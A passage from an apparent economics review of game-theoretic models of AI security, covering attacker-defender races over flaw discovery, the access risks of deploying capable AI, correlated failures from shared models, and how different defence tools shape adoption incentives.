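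Whether defenders free-ride on shared information depends on who receives it. If a security company uses warnings from all its customers to protect only those customers, its product becomes more valuable as more people buy it. Investments are then complements, and the product may need a critical mass of customers. If the company publishes the warnings, outsiders benefit without paying and have less reason to buy.

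### Finding and repairing flaws in time

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models attacks on an AI system, such as an assistant that reads documents and uses other software. It first considers when repeated testing and repair would remove every flaw. This eventually happens if the number of flaws is fixed, each flaw has at least some minimum chance of being found in every round of testing, and repairs work and last. With 1,000 flaws and a 5% chance of finding each one in a round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none remain.

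If new features keep adding flaws, some may always remain, even if the defender eventually repairs each flaw. Faster discovery then helps mainly by shortening the time each flaw is open to attack.

They next model a race. The defender first chooses how fast to find flaws and how fast to repair the system after a successful attack. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. Attacking does not pay if

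discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v · r / c,

where v is the attacker's gain for each unit of time that a flaw remains usable, r is the speed at which a unit of effort finds flaws, and c is the cost of that effort.

In the main example, both of the defender's rates start at 1 and the threshold is 4, so the attacker succeeds half the time. If AI doubles both rates, their product reaches the threshold and the attacker gives up. But if AI also lets the attacker search twice as fast at half the cost, the threshold rises to 16 and the attacker again succeeds half the time. The defender is still better off than at the start, because each successful attack lasts half as long.

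Deterrence may not be worth its cost even when it is possible. If raising the discovery rate by one unit costs 1.5 and raising the repair rate by one unit costs 2, the defender's best choice in the example is to improve both only slightly and accept a one-in-three chance of a successful attack. Deterrence becomes the best choice if the unit cost of discovery falls to 1 or that of repair falls to 0.25.

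This too is a single-defender model, so its threshold is not a critical mass. It also leaves out the benefit to other users of a program when a defender finds a flaw in it. If a thousand companies run the same program, each can wait for another to pay for the search, as in Kunreuther and Heal's class of positive spillovers.

### Why a more capable tool may spread less

A tool that repairs software needs permission to change it, and attackers who take over the tool get the same permission. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, examines this problem for AI in general. One firm decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on securing it. More capable AI is more productive, but the firm also gives it more access, which increases the damage from a breach.

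Let C be the AI's capability, M the firm's readiness to use it, and K the severity of a breach. If KC is at least 1, the best level of deployment is

C + M + 1 − 2√(KC).

With M = 2 and K = 2, improving the AI first reduces deployment and later increases it.

| Capability | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best level of deployment** | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Deployment never falls as capability improves if K is 1 or less, or if the firm can use a more capable system without giving it more access. Many firms do not yet seem able to limit access in this way. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently.

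Although the paper does not study defensive tools, its argument probably applies to those that repair software or shut out suspected intruders, because they need extensive access to be useful. It applies less to a tool that only reads logs and alerts a person. Organisations may therefore adopt AI for detection well before they let it make repairs. The paper models only one firm, so it cannot show how adoption spreads.

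### When every copy fails together

If many organisations buy the same AI tool, or different tools built on the same model, one flaw can expose them all at once. Shared suppliers already cause simultaneous failures. The World Economic Forum describes outages, none of them cyberattacks, at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in October 2025 and at Cloudflare a month later. The Amazon outage began with a configuration error and affected thousands of organisations.

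*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses institutions whose AI agents share one underlying model. The shared model creates a risk of extreme losses that does not average out as the number of agents grows. A faulty update can cause such losses by accident, and a deliberate attacker increases the risk. The attacker's gain from a flaw in the shared model may grow with the number of users while the effort needed to find it stays the same, so a widely used defence becomes a more attractive target.

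Suppose everyone in the running example has partial protection that fails completely, on average, in one year out of 100. If every copy fails in the same year, 55% of agents suffer a loss. If half the population used a second product with the same failure rate, about 33% would suffer a loss in a year when either product failed, but such years would be twice as common. The average yearly loss would rise from 5.5 to 6.6 per agent. By the usual measure of total cost, the single product is therefore better, although a bank regulator might well prefer two smaller crises to one that hit more than half of all banks.

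No agent would gain by being the first to choose the second product. If everyone else used the first product, its failure would still expose the agent to contamination. The agent's expected loss would be 6.0 with the second product, compared with 5.5 with the first. Without outside pressure, a population may therefore settle on a single supplier.

Nagaraj and Lee also find that underinvestment in prevention gets worse as the damage that each institution can spread increases. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the risk of irreversible harm. This claim about monitoring depends on their assumption that a review always comes too late to stop an irreversible action. Monitoring that delayed such actions until someone approved them would be more useful than they suggest.

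Repairs can also cause failures. Bono points out that attackers can adapt in real time, while defenders have to fix each flaw they discover without disrupting their systems. Majumdar and Chavan add that an update fixing the latest failure can undo an earlier repair. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can test the repairs, they may have to choose between leaving a flaw unrepaired and installing an untested update.

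This kind of risk lowers the value of the technology. If partial protection in the running example came with a 2% yearly chance of a bad update that did as much damage as an attack, its value would fall from 50 to 40 for a sole buyer, and from 100 to 80 if everyone had it. The price would have to fall further before anyone bought it.

### Which class of game AI defence resembles

AI defence does not belong to a single class, because different tools affect other people's incentives differently.

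| What the tool does | Effect of wider use on its value to the next buyer | Class of game |
|---|---|---|
| Stops attacks from outside but not those that arrive through trusted partners | Raises it | Partial protection (complements) |
| Detects intruders however they got in | Lowers it | Complete protection (substitutes) |
| Finds flaws in software that many organisations use | Lowers it | Positive spillovers (substitutes) |
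| Learns from attacks on all its customers and protects only them | Raises it | Complements |
| Diverts attackers to organisations without it | Raises it | Complements, with a risk of overinvestment |

The most common uses in the World Economic Forum's survey seem closer to complete protection. A filter that recognises phishing can stop a message from a partner's hijacked account as well as one from a stranger. Shortening a breach also limits the damage wherever the breach began. In the running example, a tool that halved every loss would be worth 275 to a sole buyer. If it also halved the threats each user passed on, it would be worth about 182 once everyone had it. Adoption of such tools should grow gradually as they get cheaper, with no critical mass. It should stay below the best level because the remaining organisations free-ride.

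Stronger attackers could make complementarity more common. With a direct risk of 10%, Chan and Ortiz's condition for complements requires protection to let through more than 90% of the contamination. If attackers' AI raised the direct risk to 40%, this threshold would fall to 60%, and many more imperfect tools would meet it.

Free-riding could also weaken because attackers exploit published flaws quickly. Suppose complete protection costs 300, and adopters publish more flaws as their share grows, gradually raising the direct risk to unprotected organisations from 10% to 35%. Protection would then be worth at least 350 to every agent at any adoption share, so everyone would buy it. Without this rise in risk, adoption would stop at 64%. Full adoption would eliminate losses, but each agent's expected cost would still be 300, the same as at 64% adoption.
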